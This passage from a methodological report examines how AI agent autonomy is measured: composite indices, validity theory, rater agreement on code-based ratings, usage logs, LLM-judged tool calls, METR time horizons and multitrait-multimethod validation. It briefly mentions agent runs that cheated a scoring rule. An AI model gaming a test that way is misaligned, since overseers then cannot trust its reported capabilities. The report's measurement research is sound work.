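Agent B is the more autonomous on the first index and agent A on the second, though the teams agree on every score.

Equal weighting is also a choice, and it can make some parts of a measure count more than others. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A plain average over questions makes law count almost six times as much as chemistry. An indicator also counts more when its scores vary more. If agents range from 1 to 5 on human relationship but nearly all get 3 or 4 for decision sophistication, the sum will rank them mostly by human relationship.

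Avila et al. (2015) list choice-based, statistical, researcher-based and combined methods for setting weights. An expert panel could fix the weights in advance, which would at least stop them from changing with the outcome. Rhemtulla and colleagues accept composites with fixed weights, but add that nobody would say the indicators "measure" the composite they form.

Such an index still has to be useful. Borsboom and colleagues discuss socioeconomic status, which researchers might build from income, education and neighbourhood. The main reason to treat it as one variable is that it predicts outcomes such as health, and researchers can test whether it acts as one variable in those predictions. They could test an autonomy index the same way by predicting, say, the number of harmful actions that nobody caught in time, first from the index and then from its three dimensions separately. If the separate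 scores clearly predicted better for new agents, adding them up would lose useful information.

Edwards rejects formative measurement altogether. He compares it to using one survey question to get a single rating of three different things, and he objects that it treats every indicator as free of error. That assumption is nearly true of an approval setting read from a configuration file, but not of a rater's score for decision sophistication. His objections are another reason to report a profile, though they apply less strongly to an index with published weights that is presented only as a summary.

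### What causes the scores

Borsboom's account of validity is stricter. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) says that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the same account in a journal article. On this account, a test is either valid or not, and validation is the work of finding out which. The mainstream view, which Borsboom quotes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, is that validity is a judgement of how far evidence supports the uses people make of scores.

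On the causal account, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Correlation isn't enough, because almost everything correlates with everything else. Inspecting an agent's approval setting easily passes this test, because the setting exists and changing it changes what the inspector writes down. A measure of the tendency to go ahead without asking might also pass, if that tendency is one real property of the model. A weighted sum of three dimensions doesn't pass, because people calculate it from the scores, so it can't have caused them. Someone who accepts this account could still publish a formative index, but shouldn't claim that it measures autonomy.

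Psychologists usually can't test such causal claims directly, since nobody knows how to raise a person's intelligence by a chosen amount. Borsboom doesn't require a direct test, but one is often possible for agents. A researcher can change the approval rule, then restore it and swap in a stronger model. If the autonomy rating measures permission, it should change with the rule but not with the model.

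The yes-or-no verdict on validity is less useful to a regulator, who also needs to know how large the errors are. A test can be valid in Borsboom's sense and still be very noisy. Borsboom leaves the question of how well a test measures to other parts of measurement theory, so a causal argument can't replace the reliability checks.

### When the right level depends on the task

A different objection is that autonomy has no sensible general score because the right amount depends on the situation. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, provide evidence for the premise. They asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. Three language models then sorted the written answers onto five levels, adapted from a 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris:

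1. AI has no role.
2. AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto.
5. AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

The analysis covered 1,535 responses about particular tasks from 448 developers. The highest level the developer accepted was level 3 or below in 74% of responses, level 4 in 10% and level 5 in 16%. The median was level 3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, but level 2 for design and for work such as mentoring and communication. The odds of accepting a higher level were 67% greater for quality and risk work than for coding and other development work, and 58% lower for design and planning than for that same development work.

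Developers also differed a great deal in the levels they accepted. The measured features of tasks and developers explained about 7% of the variation in accepted levels, but allowing each developer a personal baseline raised this to 49%. That baseline also accounted for several responses coming from the same person. In a study of agents, a baseline for each base model would similarly account for several agents sharing the same model.

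These figures come from one company that is enthusiastic about AI, and from the minority of invited developers who wrote usable answers. More importantly, they show how much autonomy people would accept, not how much any agent has. The right level of autonomy can depend on the task, but that is not an objection to measuring it, because rating an agent at level 4 doesn't imply that it should be at that level.

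The study makes it harder to give each product a single score. If a developer lets an agent run tests at level 5 but limits it to suggestions for system design, an average of 3.5 describes neither arrangement. The case would have to be a deployment doing a particular kind of task. Choudhuri and colleagues did something close to this by treating each combination of developer, work category and task as one case.

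They also argue that different considerations determine whether AI may act and whether it may decide. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI do the work (an odds ratio of 0.82, where 1 means no association). Those who identified with a task were less likely to give up the final decision (0.78), and those who found it demanding were more likely to give it up (1.20). But accountability also had an odds ratio of 0.91 for giving up the decision, and identifying with the task had one of 0.89 for letting AI do the work. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the same considerations may well affect both choices, which weakens the case for scoring acting and deciding separately.

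## Instruments that score autonomy and how consistently they do it

Researchers have already built several instruments that produce something like an autonomy score. They look at different things, so they also differ in what counts as one case and in which proposed dimension they bear on:

| Instrument | What it records | One case is | Closest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | What the software lets an agent do, and when it consults a person | An application | Human relationship, plus permissions that fit none of the three |
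| Usage records | How long an agent works, and how often people approve or interrupt | A turn or session | Human relationship |
| Ratings by a language model | Who seems to be directing the work | A tool call or session | Human relationship or decision sophistication |
| Task-based tests | The hardest tasks an agent completes without help | A model in a scaffold | Task scope |
| Questionnaires | How autonomous a system seems | One person's impression | None |

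### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues rate an application from its source code, without running it. They give each of five attributes a lower, middle or higher level of autonomy:

- **Actions:** the agent only converses, uses tools that someone set up in advance, or can run any code.
- **Environment:** it works inside a container (a sealed-off part of the computer) with extra limits, in an ordinary container, or directly on the machine with internet access.
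- **Orchestration:** its steps follow a fixed order, vary within a set limit, or have no set end.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** it always consults the user, consults only about when to stop, or never does.
- **Observability:** users get a dashboard or explanations, only logs exist, or there are no logs.

Raters look for particular settings in the code. AutoGen's setting for human input, for example, gives the human-in-the-loop level almost directly.

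Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the applications. If two raters label an application "higher" and the third labels it "middle", one of the three pairs agrees, so that application contributes 1/3 to the average. Pₑ is the agreement expected if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. If 20% of labels are "lower", 30% are "middle" and 50% are "higher", Pₑ is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5², or 0.38. If P is 0.79, kappa is then (0.79 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.66.

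The overall kappa was 0.64, which a common convention calls "substantial" agreement (0.61 to 0.80). The attributes varied a lot:

| Attribute | Applications at lower, middle, higher | Kappa | Chance agreement | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Human-in-the-loop | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Observability | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |
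| Actions | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |

Cihon and colleagues published the kappas and the levels the raters finally agreed on. The last two columns are estimates from those figures, on the assumption that the raters' individual labels had the same mix of levels as the final ones.

Actions were hard to rate because what an AutoGen agent can do depends on any custom tools or other frameworks that developers add, as well as on AutoGen's own setting for running code. A rater has to find these additions and judge how much more they let the agent do. Environment and observability raised similar problems. An agent in a container may still reach other systems through their APIs, and logs that help a developer may be useless to a user.

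The kappa for actions may also be low because eight of the ten applications ended up at the higher level. Labels assigned at random in that proportion would agree about 68% of the time, which leaves little room to do better than chance. The raters probably agreed on actions about as often as on orchestration, even though the kappa for actions is less than half as large. With the same instructions, a sample that included some chat-only applications might well produce a higher kappa.

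The overall kappa has the opposite problem. It is well above 0.54, the average of the five separate kappas, probably because it pools attributes with very different mixes of labels. A rater who knew only that most of these applications can run code and all of them keep logs would often agree with colleagues without being able to tell one application from another. The mix of 20%, 30% and 50% in the example above is the pooled mix of final labels, and it gives nearly the published kappa. For comparing applications on one attribute, the kappa for that attribute is the better measure.

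Even those are rough, because with ten applications, one rater changing one label could move the kappa for actions by 0.1 or more. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the levels, so it treats a disagreement between lower and higher the same as one between middle and higher. A weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, would suit an ordered scale better.

The human-in-the-loop attribute would still have problems even with better agreement. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, but their levels don't distinguish the two. An agent set to "always" may also continue after a delay if its developer supplied an automatic reply. And an agent that talks to the user can run many others that never do.

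### Usage records

Code inspection can't show what happens once people use an agent. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code by timing each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. A computer does the timing, so there are no raters to disagree. It is harder to tell whether changes in turn length reflect changes in autonomy.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. So Claude Code became much more autonomous or hardly changed, depending on the percentile. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly for reasons other than a change in the agent. Anthropic suspects that two things contributed: the number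 of users doubled by mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Approval rates have a similar weakness. Experienced users chose full auto-approval about twice as often as newer users, but Anthropic notes that some may have just been changing the default setting, manual approval, to suit their preferences.

That default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, in place of a person approving each action. A user who never changed the settings would previously have counted as approving everything by hand, but would now count as approving very little. A jump in auto-approval after August 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that people trust the agent more. It also isn't obvious that the agent has become more autonomous, because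 although it consults people less, the check still blocks some of its actions.

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counts how many actions each user prompt sets off. The average was around 10, with about 5 in typical novice sessions and about 12 in expert ones. Experts' choice of tasks could explain part of this difference, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and the model family. The count therefore reflects both the agent and its user.

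### Ratings by a language model

Logs record that an agent edited a file, but not whether it did so without being told to. To estimate this, Anthropic had Claude read individual tool calls in context and score each from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be operating independently. The calls came from the interface customers use to build their own agents.

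Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0, cryptocurrency trades 7.7, and retrieving patients' medical records 3.2. These results are sensible, but they don't show how consistent the scores are. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level so that it could account for things nobody had anticipated. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare actions and puts little weight on any single score.

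The validation it describes is more informative about a related yes-or-no judgement, whether a human was involved in a call. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a user's message that an agent was only moderating or analysing could mislead it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It also validated its classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the underlying customer records.

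Anthropic's post gives no agreement statistic for the 1 to 10 scores themselves. A basic check would have Claude score the same calls twice, then have another model and some people score them too. Customers' records can't be used for this, but the June study took examples from SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding sessions that human raters could read.

The June study also comes closest to measuring decision sophistication as a share of the choices. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a session, sorts them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and credits each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions. It is reassuring that action counts and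 decision shares move together, since the counts come from the session's structure and the shares from its content.

But the shares depend on how the classifier divides up a session. Suppose a user chooses a database, a deadline and a page layout, and Claude chooses two features to build. The user made three of the five planning decisions, or 60%. If the classifier treats the database and the layout as one technical choice, the user's share falls to 50%. The deadline also counts as much as the layout, though it may matter far more.

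Anthropic checked its classifiers against records that Claude Code keeps automatically. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports the labels for kinds of work, but it doesn't test whether the classifiers correctly identify who made which decision. The classifiers also agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, which is a low standard. Anthropic warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

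### Time horizons

The best-known number in discussions of agent autonomy is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has the agent attempt each task six times without help, checks for runs that cheated the scoring rule, and fits a curve:

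logit P(success) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model from earlier in the report, with human time used as the measure of difficulty. With t in minutes, α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the logit is zero when log₂(t) = 6, so the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. The agent's chance of success is about 77% on a 16-minute task and 23% on a 256-minute task. Its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes.

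METR's time horizon relates to task scope, and mostly to difficulty. METR says it isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon might involve well under an hour of work by the agent. The test also excludes human involvement by design, so it can't measure how often an agent would normally ask for approval.

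Anthropic says that its turn durations and METR's horizons aren't directly comparable. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. METR's figure is how long the tasks take a person, and it comes from an idealised setting with no user and no real consequences. Anthropic's is elapsed time in real use, which includes questions and interruptions and depends on factors such as the model's speed. Anthropic still thinks the two findings together suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true, but the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure how much less.

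Horizons have also grown past what the original tasks could measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had already acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks the latest models failed. In May 2026 it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

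METR's newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, for instance, METR's staff considered none of them useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be left with open-ended work.

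The human times also introduce errors. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. People typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of tasks METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an agent with a measured horizon of 8 hours could have a true horizon of 3.5 or 18 hours.

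The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so a researcher studying the trend can rely on the measure more than a regulator who wants to impose extra oversight once horizons reach eight hours. Even so, equal multiples on the trend don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

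### The most complex task handled reliably

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to using human time, because it mixes the demands of a task with the abilities of whoever attempted it. They count steps instead. Software takes the record of an agent's run and groups low-level actions, such as clicks, into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts in a title. A task's complexity is the number of the most detailed steps it contains, and an agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it succeeds often enough:

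autonomy = max {k : success rate at complexity k ≥ H}

The user chooses the threshold H. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95%, 90%, 78%, 82% and 60% of tasks at complexities 1 to 5. With H at 80%, its autonomy is 4, even though it misses the threshold at complexity 3. With H at 85%, its autonomy is 2. Wang and colleagues also require statistical confidence in the success rate, which should remove some chance results from small samples, but the score still depends on H.

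They define autonomy as completing a task "without direct human intervention", but their formula measures capability, because it leaves out what the agent is allowed to do without asking. The steps also come from agents' own runs, so an agent that takes unnecessary steps could make a task look more complex than it is, unless the grouping removes those steps.

Wang and colleagues checked the complexity levels by having a language model compare pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels. The model judged the supposedly more complex task to be more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. Guessing would get 50%, so correcting for chance as kappa does gives about 0.65. That is decent agreement for neighbouring levels, which should be the hardest to tell apart, but the judge was a language model reading task descriptions rather than a person who had done the tasks. The high levels also contain few tasks.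 Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had a complexity of 6 or less, so the data provide little evidence about how agents would handle harder tasks in other fields.

### How autonomous a system seems

Questionnaires such as the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale ask people how autonomous a robot seems to them. Reliability here often means that a respondent's answers to different items agree, and the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items on the same scale with an average correlation of r:

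α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Six items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.86, which most psychologists would accept.

Perceived autonomy is a different construct from autonomy. In many human-robot interaction experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot while participants believe it acts by itself. They might all rate it as highly autonomous on a questionnaire with excellent internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha), even though the robot makes no decisions. Conversely, a coding agent that constantly posts polite updates but never waits for a reply could seem less autonomous than it is. Rewording its messages would change its questionnaire scores without changing what it does or is permitted to do.

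Users' perceptions of an agent's autonomy can be worth measuring because people may watch an agent less closely if they think it can manage alone, which affects how safe it is in use. But it would be a mistake to reject a code-based score because it disagrees with those perceptions.

### What more runs and more raters add

Raters can disagree about an agent, and the agent itself can behave differently from one run to the next. If several raters score several runs of each agent, a simple model for the reliability of the average is:

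reliability = A / (A + R/r + M/m)

A is the variance from real differences between agents, R is the variance from raters disagreeing about particular agents, and M is the variance between runs. The numbers of raters and runs are r and m. If A is 0.5, R is 0.3 and M is 0.2, one rater and one run give a reliability of 0.5. Three raters raise it to 0.63, and three raters with four runs raise it to 0.77. With a single run, adding raters could not raise it above 0.71, because they would all be scoring the same unrepresentative run.

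M is zero for code inspection because the code doesn't change between readings. This makes the method look more reliable than one based on behaviour, but only because it leaves out real variation in behaviour. R can't be estimated from a single rater. Presgraves scored six systems alone, so the consistency of those scores is unknown.

Repeated runs of one AI system on one task usually carry less information than the same number of independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of such runs. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rate that METR's kind of model predicts from how long the task takes humans, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. If the correlation between runs were 0.6, six runs would carry only as much information as 1.5 independent ones, by the formula for related cases in the previous section. New tasks would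 therefore improve an estimate of general ability more than extra runs on old ones.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding differences between tasks that an average hides. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on around a third of tasks lasting about 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Permission-seeking could vary in the same way. One agent might always ask before deleting customer records and never before deleting temporary files, while another asks at random half the time. Both could have the same average, but a company could plan its oversight around only the first agent.

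Extra raters help most when they make different mistakes. Averaging ten of Claude's scores for the same tool call would reduce random variation, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that Claude makes every time. A different model might not make the same mistake, and people who can see how the agent was set up probably wouldn't.

### Errors in a chain of automated judges

Model ratings often require several judgements. To find the user's share of planning decisions, a classifier has to identify a decision, determine that it matters, label it as planning or execution, and attribute it to the right party. If each judgement is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right for 66% of decisions (0.9⁴). The average share can still be close to the true value if the errors are equal in both directions.

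Errors that mostly go one way don't cancel out. Anthropic reports that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop in some way, but its manual check suggests that Claude more often errs by finding human involvement where there is none. If Claude caught every real case and also wrongly found a human in a third of the other calls, the true share would be about 60%. If it was wrong about only a tenth of them, the true share would be 70%. A larger sample wouldn't help to decide between these, because with nearly a million calls the sampling error is already tiny. Deciding requires an error rate from a random sample that people have labelled by hand.

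Comparisons between groups can still be valid despite such errors if the error rate is similar in each group. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If the true share were 60% in both groups, classifier error could explain the whole difference only if Claude mislabeled about 68% of the calls without human involvement on the simplest tasks and only 18% on the most complex. A gap in accuracy that large seems unlikely, so people probably are less involved in the most complex tasks, though perhaps not by the full 20 points.

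## Testing whether measures of one dimension agree and different dimensions separate

A reliable instrument can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave language models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. The answers were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 on each of five scales. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated only 0.09 on average with the self-reports, and the correlation for caution was slightly negative. A researcher who had checked only reliability would have accepted the questionnaire. The study tested models answering ordinary prompts, not agents, and did not measure autonomy.

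Researchers need at least two different ways of measuring the same property to check whether the measures agree. They also need measures of other properties, because two instruments can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are supposed to measure.

### Nine measures and 36 correlations

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every score as a mixture of a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers measure several traits by several methods each, and put all the correlations in one table. For the three proposed dimensions of autonomy, the measures might be:

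| | Code inspection | Run logs | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Range of tools and number of steps the code allows | Number of meaningful steps in the tasks it takes on | Judged range and complexity of its tasks |
| Human relationship | Approval settings | Share of actions taken without approval | Judged involvement of people |
| Decision sophistication | Whether the order of steps is fixed in advance | Share of planning decisions the agent makes | Judged share of planning and choosing |

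Every agent in the sample needs a score on all nine measures, which form 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2). Nine pairs compare the same dimension across two methods, such as approval settings in the code and approvals in the logs. Another nine compare different dimensions within one method, such as a rater's scores for task scope and decision sophistication. The remaining 18 differ in both dimension and method.

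Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for passing:

1. Correlations for the same dimension across methods should be clearly above zero, and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations that its two measures have with measures sharing neither their dimension nor their method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations that its two measures have with other dimensions measured in the same way.
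4. The dimensions should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. If human relationship and decision sophistication are the closest pair in the code, they should be the closest pair in the logs and ratings too.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity. In this design, each same-dimension correlation must exceed four other correlations under the second criterion and four more under the third. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the third criterion was probably typical of research on individual differences.

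### How a method can create a correlation

Suppose each score is the sum of a part that reflects its dimension, a part that reflects its method, and noise. Let d be the share of the variance that comes from the dimension, m the share that comes from the method, and φ the correlation between any two dimensions. If a method affects all three dimensions equally, and the methods have nothing to do with each other, the expected correlations are:

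| Pair of measures | Expected correlation | d = 0.5, φ = 0.4, m = 0.2 | Same, but m = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, different methods | d | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different dimensions, same method | φd + m | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Different in both | φd | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The measures pass when m is 0.2 but fail the third criterion when it is 0.35, although the dimensions are equally distinct in both cases. The measures pass only if m is less than d(1 − φ), which is 0.3 here.

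A researcher with only one method would see only the 0.40 correlation. It could come from moderately related dimensions plus a method effect, as in the table, or from dimensions that correlate at 0.8 with no method effect, since 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.40.

Method effects can be large when people do the rating. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 within the peer ratings, while the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 across the two methods. The children apparently had a general opinion of each classmate and gave every trait a similar score. Someone who thinks of a coding agent as "very autonomous" might likewise give similar scores to its task scope, human relationship and decision sophistication.

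A survey of developers gives some idea of how much autonomy ratings depend on the rater. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 development activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in their answers, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. Much of the variation between developers may be real, because they do supervise agents differently, but some could come from using the scale differently. If the whole 27.6% came from scale use, and each agent had a different rater who scored all three dimensions, m would be about 0.28. In the example above, that would raise the correlations between different dimensions to about 0.48, almost as high as the 0.50 for the same dimension. Using separate raters for each dimension would largely remove this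 problem.

### A worked example with ten AutoGen applications

The ratings that Cihon and colleagues made by inspecting code are the nearest thing to published data for part of such a matrix. They group their five attributes into two: actions and environment make up "impact", and orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability make up "oversight". With lower, middle and higher autonomy coded as 1, 2 and 3, their final ratings are:

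| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human-in-the-loop | Observability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Composio | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Sibyl System | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Dream Team | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| GraphRAG | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| AutoTx | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Letta | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
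| h2oGPT | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Langflow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-Academic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Cihon and colleagues published no correlations between attributes, so the figures here are this text's own calculation. For actions and environment, the products of the two attributes' deviations from their averages sum to 2.2, and the squared deviations sum to 1.6 and 4.4. The correlation is therefore 2.2/√(1.6 × 4.4), or 0.83. The same calculation for the other pairs within each group gives:

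| Pair | Group | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and environment | Impact | 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| Orchestration and human-in-the-loop | Oversight | 0.09 | −0.57 to 0.68 |
| Orchestration and observability | Oversight | −0.14 | −0.71 to 0.53 |
| Human-in-the-loop and observability | Oversight | −0.37 | −0.81 to 0.34 |

The intervals come from a standard formula that assumes normally distributed scores. Three-level ratings are not normally distributed, so the intervals give only a rough indication of how imprecise estimates from ten cases are.

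The two impact attributes, actions and environment, seem to belong together, but the three oversight attributes don't. Orchestration correlates at 0.43 with actions and 0.52 with environment, and human-in-the-loop correlates at 0.31 and 0.37. Both correlate more strongly with the impact attributes than with each other. The negative correlation between human-in-the-loop and observability could reflect real compensation, if developers whose agents never consult the user tend to provide a dashboard instead, but it could also easily be chance.

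Even the 0.83 correlation depends heavily on GraphRAG and AutoTx, the only applications that scored below 3 on actions. Without GraphRAG it falls to 0.66, and without both, the actions scores don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. The 0.83 is also surprisingly high for ratings this noisy. If the published kappas for actions and environment (0.30 and 0.60) roughly equal one rater's reliability, averaging three raters would give reliabilities of about 0.56 and 0.82. If the rating errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the expected correlation would then be at most 0.68, even if the attributes were the same thing. The same three people rated both attributes, so their general impression of an application may have influenced both scores.

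Small samples of AI systems have misled researchers before. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models on two safety benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in recorded agent runs, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Across seven models, the rate at which a model correctly judged safe runs to be safe on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

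The AutoGen paper is inconsistent about observability scores. According to its text, no application received a lower score, but its table puts five applications at the lower level and none at the higher one. The calculation above follows the table, which also better fits the paper's explanation that open-source developers care about transparency and therefore keep logs. If the table had placed every application one level too low, each total would be one point higher, but adding one to every observability score would not change the correlations.

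AutoTx, h2oGPT, Composio and Dream Team all have a total score of 11, but each has a different profile. AutoTx uses preset tools inside a container and never consults its user. h2oGPT can run any code directly on the machine with internet access, but it consults its user about when to stop and provides a dashboard or explanations. Someone worried about these risks would probably add a human check to AutoTx but start by putting h2oGPT in a container.

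These correlations all compare different attributes measured by one method, so they fill in only part of the matrix. They can't show whether the 0.83 reflects the applications or the way people read code. Impact and oversight also don't correspond to the three proposed dimensions, since neither covers task scope as such. Going further would require logs and independent ratings for the same ten applications, and preferably for many more. Cihon and colleagues suggest comparing code inspection with tests of running systems. Feng and colleagues propose that human users keep a diary of their involvement while automated users log theirs. If human users did both, researchers would have two methods of measuring human relationship.

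### Comparisons across methods

Nobody seems to have published a complete matrix for agent autonomy, but a few studies compare methods of measuring other traits. The closest, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), compared models' behaviour in 27,803 records of agent runs, covering 80 models in 50 scaffolds, with the models' answers to a human personality questionnaire. Planfulness, the behavioural tendency to state a plan at almost every step, should match self-reported conscientiousness, but the correlation was only 0.12. The largest correlation for any matched pair was 0.20 in size, and it was in the wrong direction. In people, such correlations are usually around 0.30.

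This fails the first criterion. An agent's answer about how much it decides for itself might have little to do with its behaviour, so asking is a risky substitute for inspecting its code or logs, even though it is much easier. The planfulness measure isn't a substitute for decision sophistication either, because an agent that carefully restates a plan its user wrote could score highly on it without having chosen anything.

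In Contreras's study, people and language-model judges agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. This may be because language models share ideas about what a good assistant sounds like, whether they are describing themselves or judging others. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one trait and 25 models, but it is a reason to be careful with autonomy data such as Anthropic's. There, a language model both rates tool calls and works out who made each decision, so the two measures arguably share a single method.

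In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to language models playing particular people. They measured six personality traits by questionnaire, by multiple-choice scenarios with fixed scoring, and by free answers that a language model scored. On the three datasets, scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more than scores for different traits in 68%, 75% and 63% of tests. So the procedure can be used on AI systems and can give a mostly positive result. However, one model produced all three sets of answers for each persona, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of the agreement comes from that model's style.

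### What happened with 56 benchmarks

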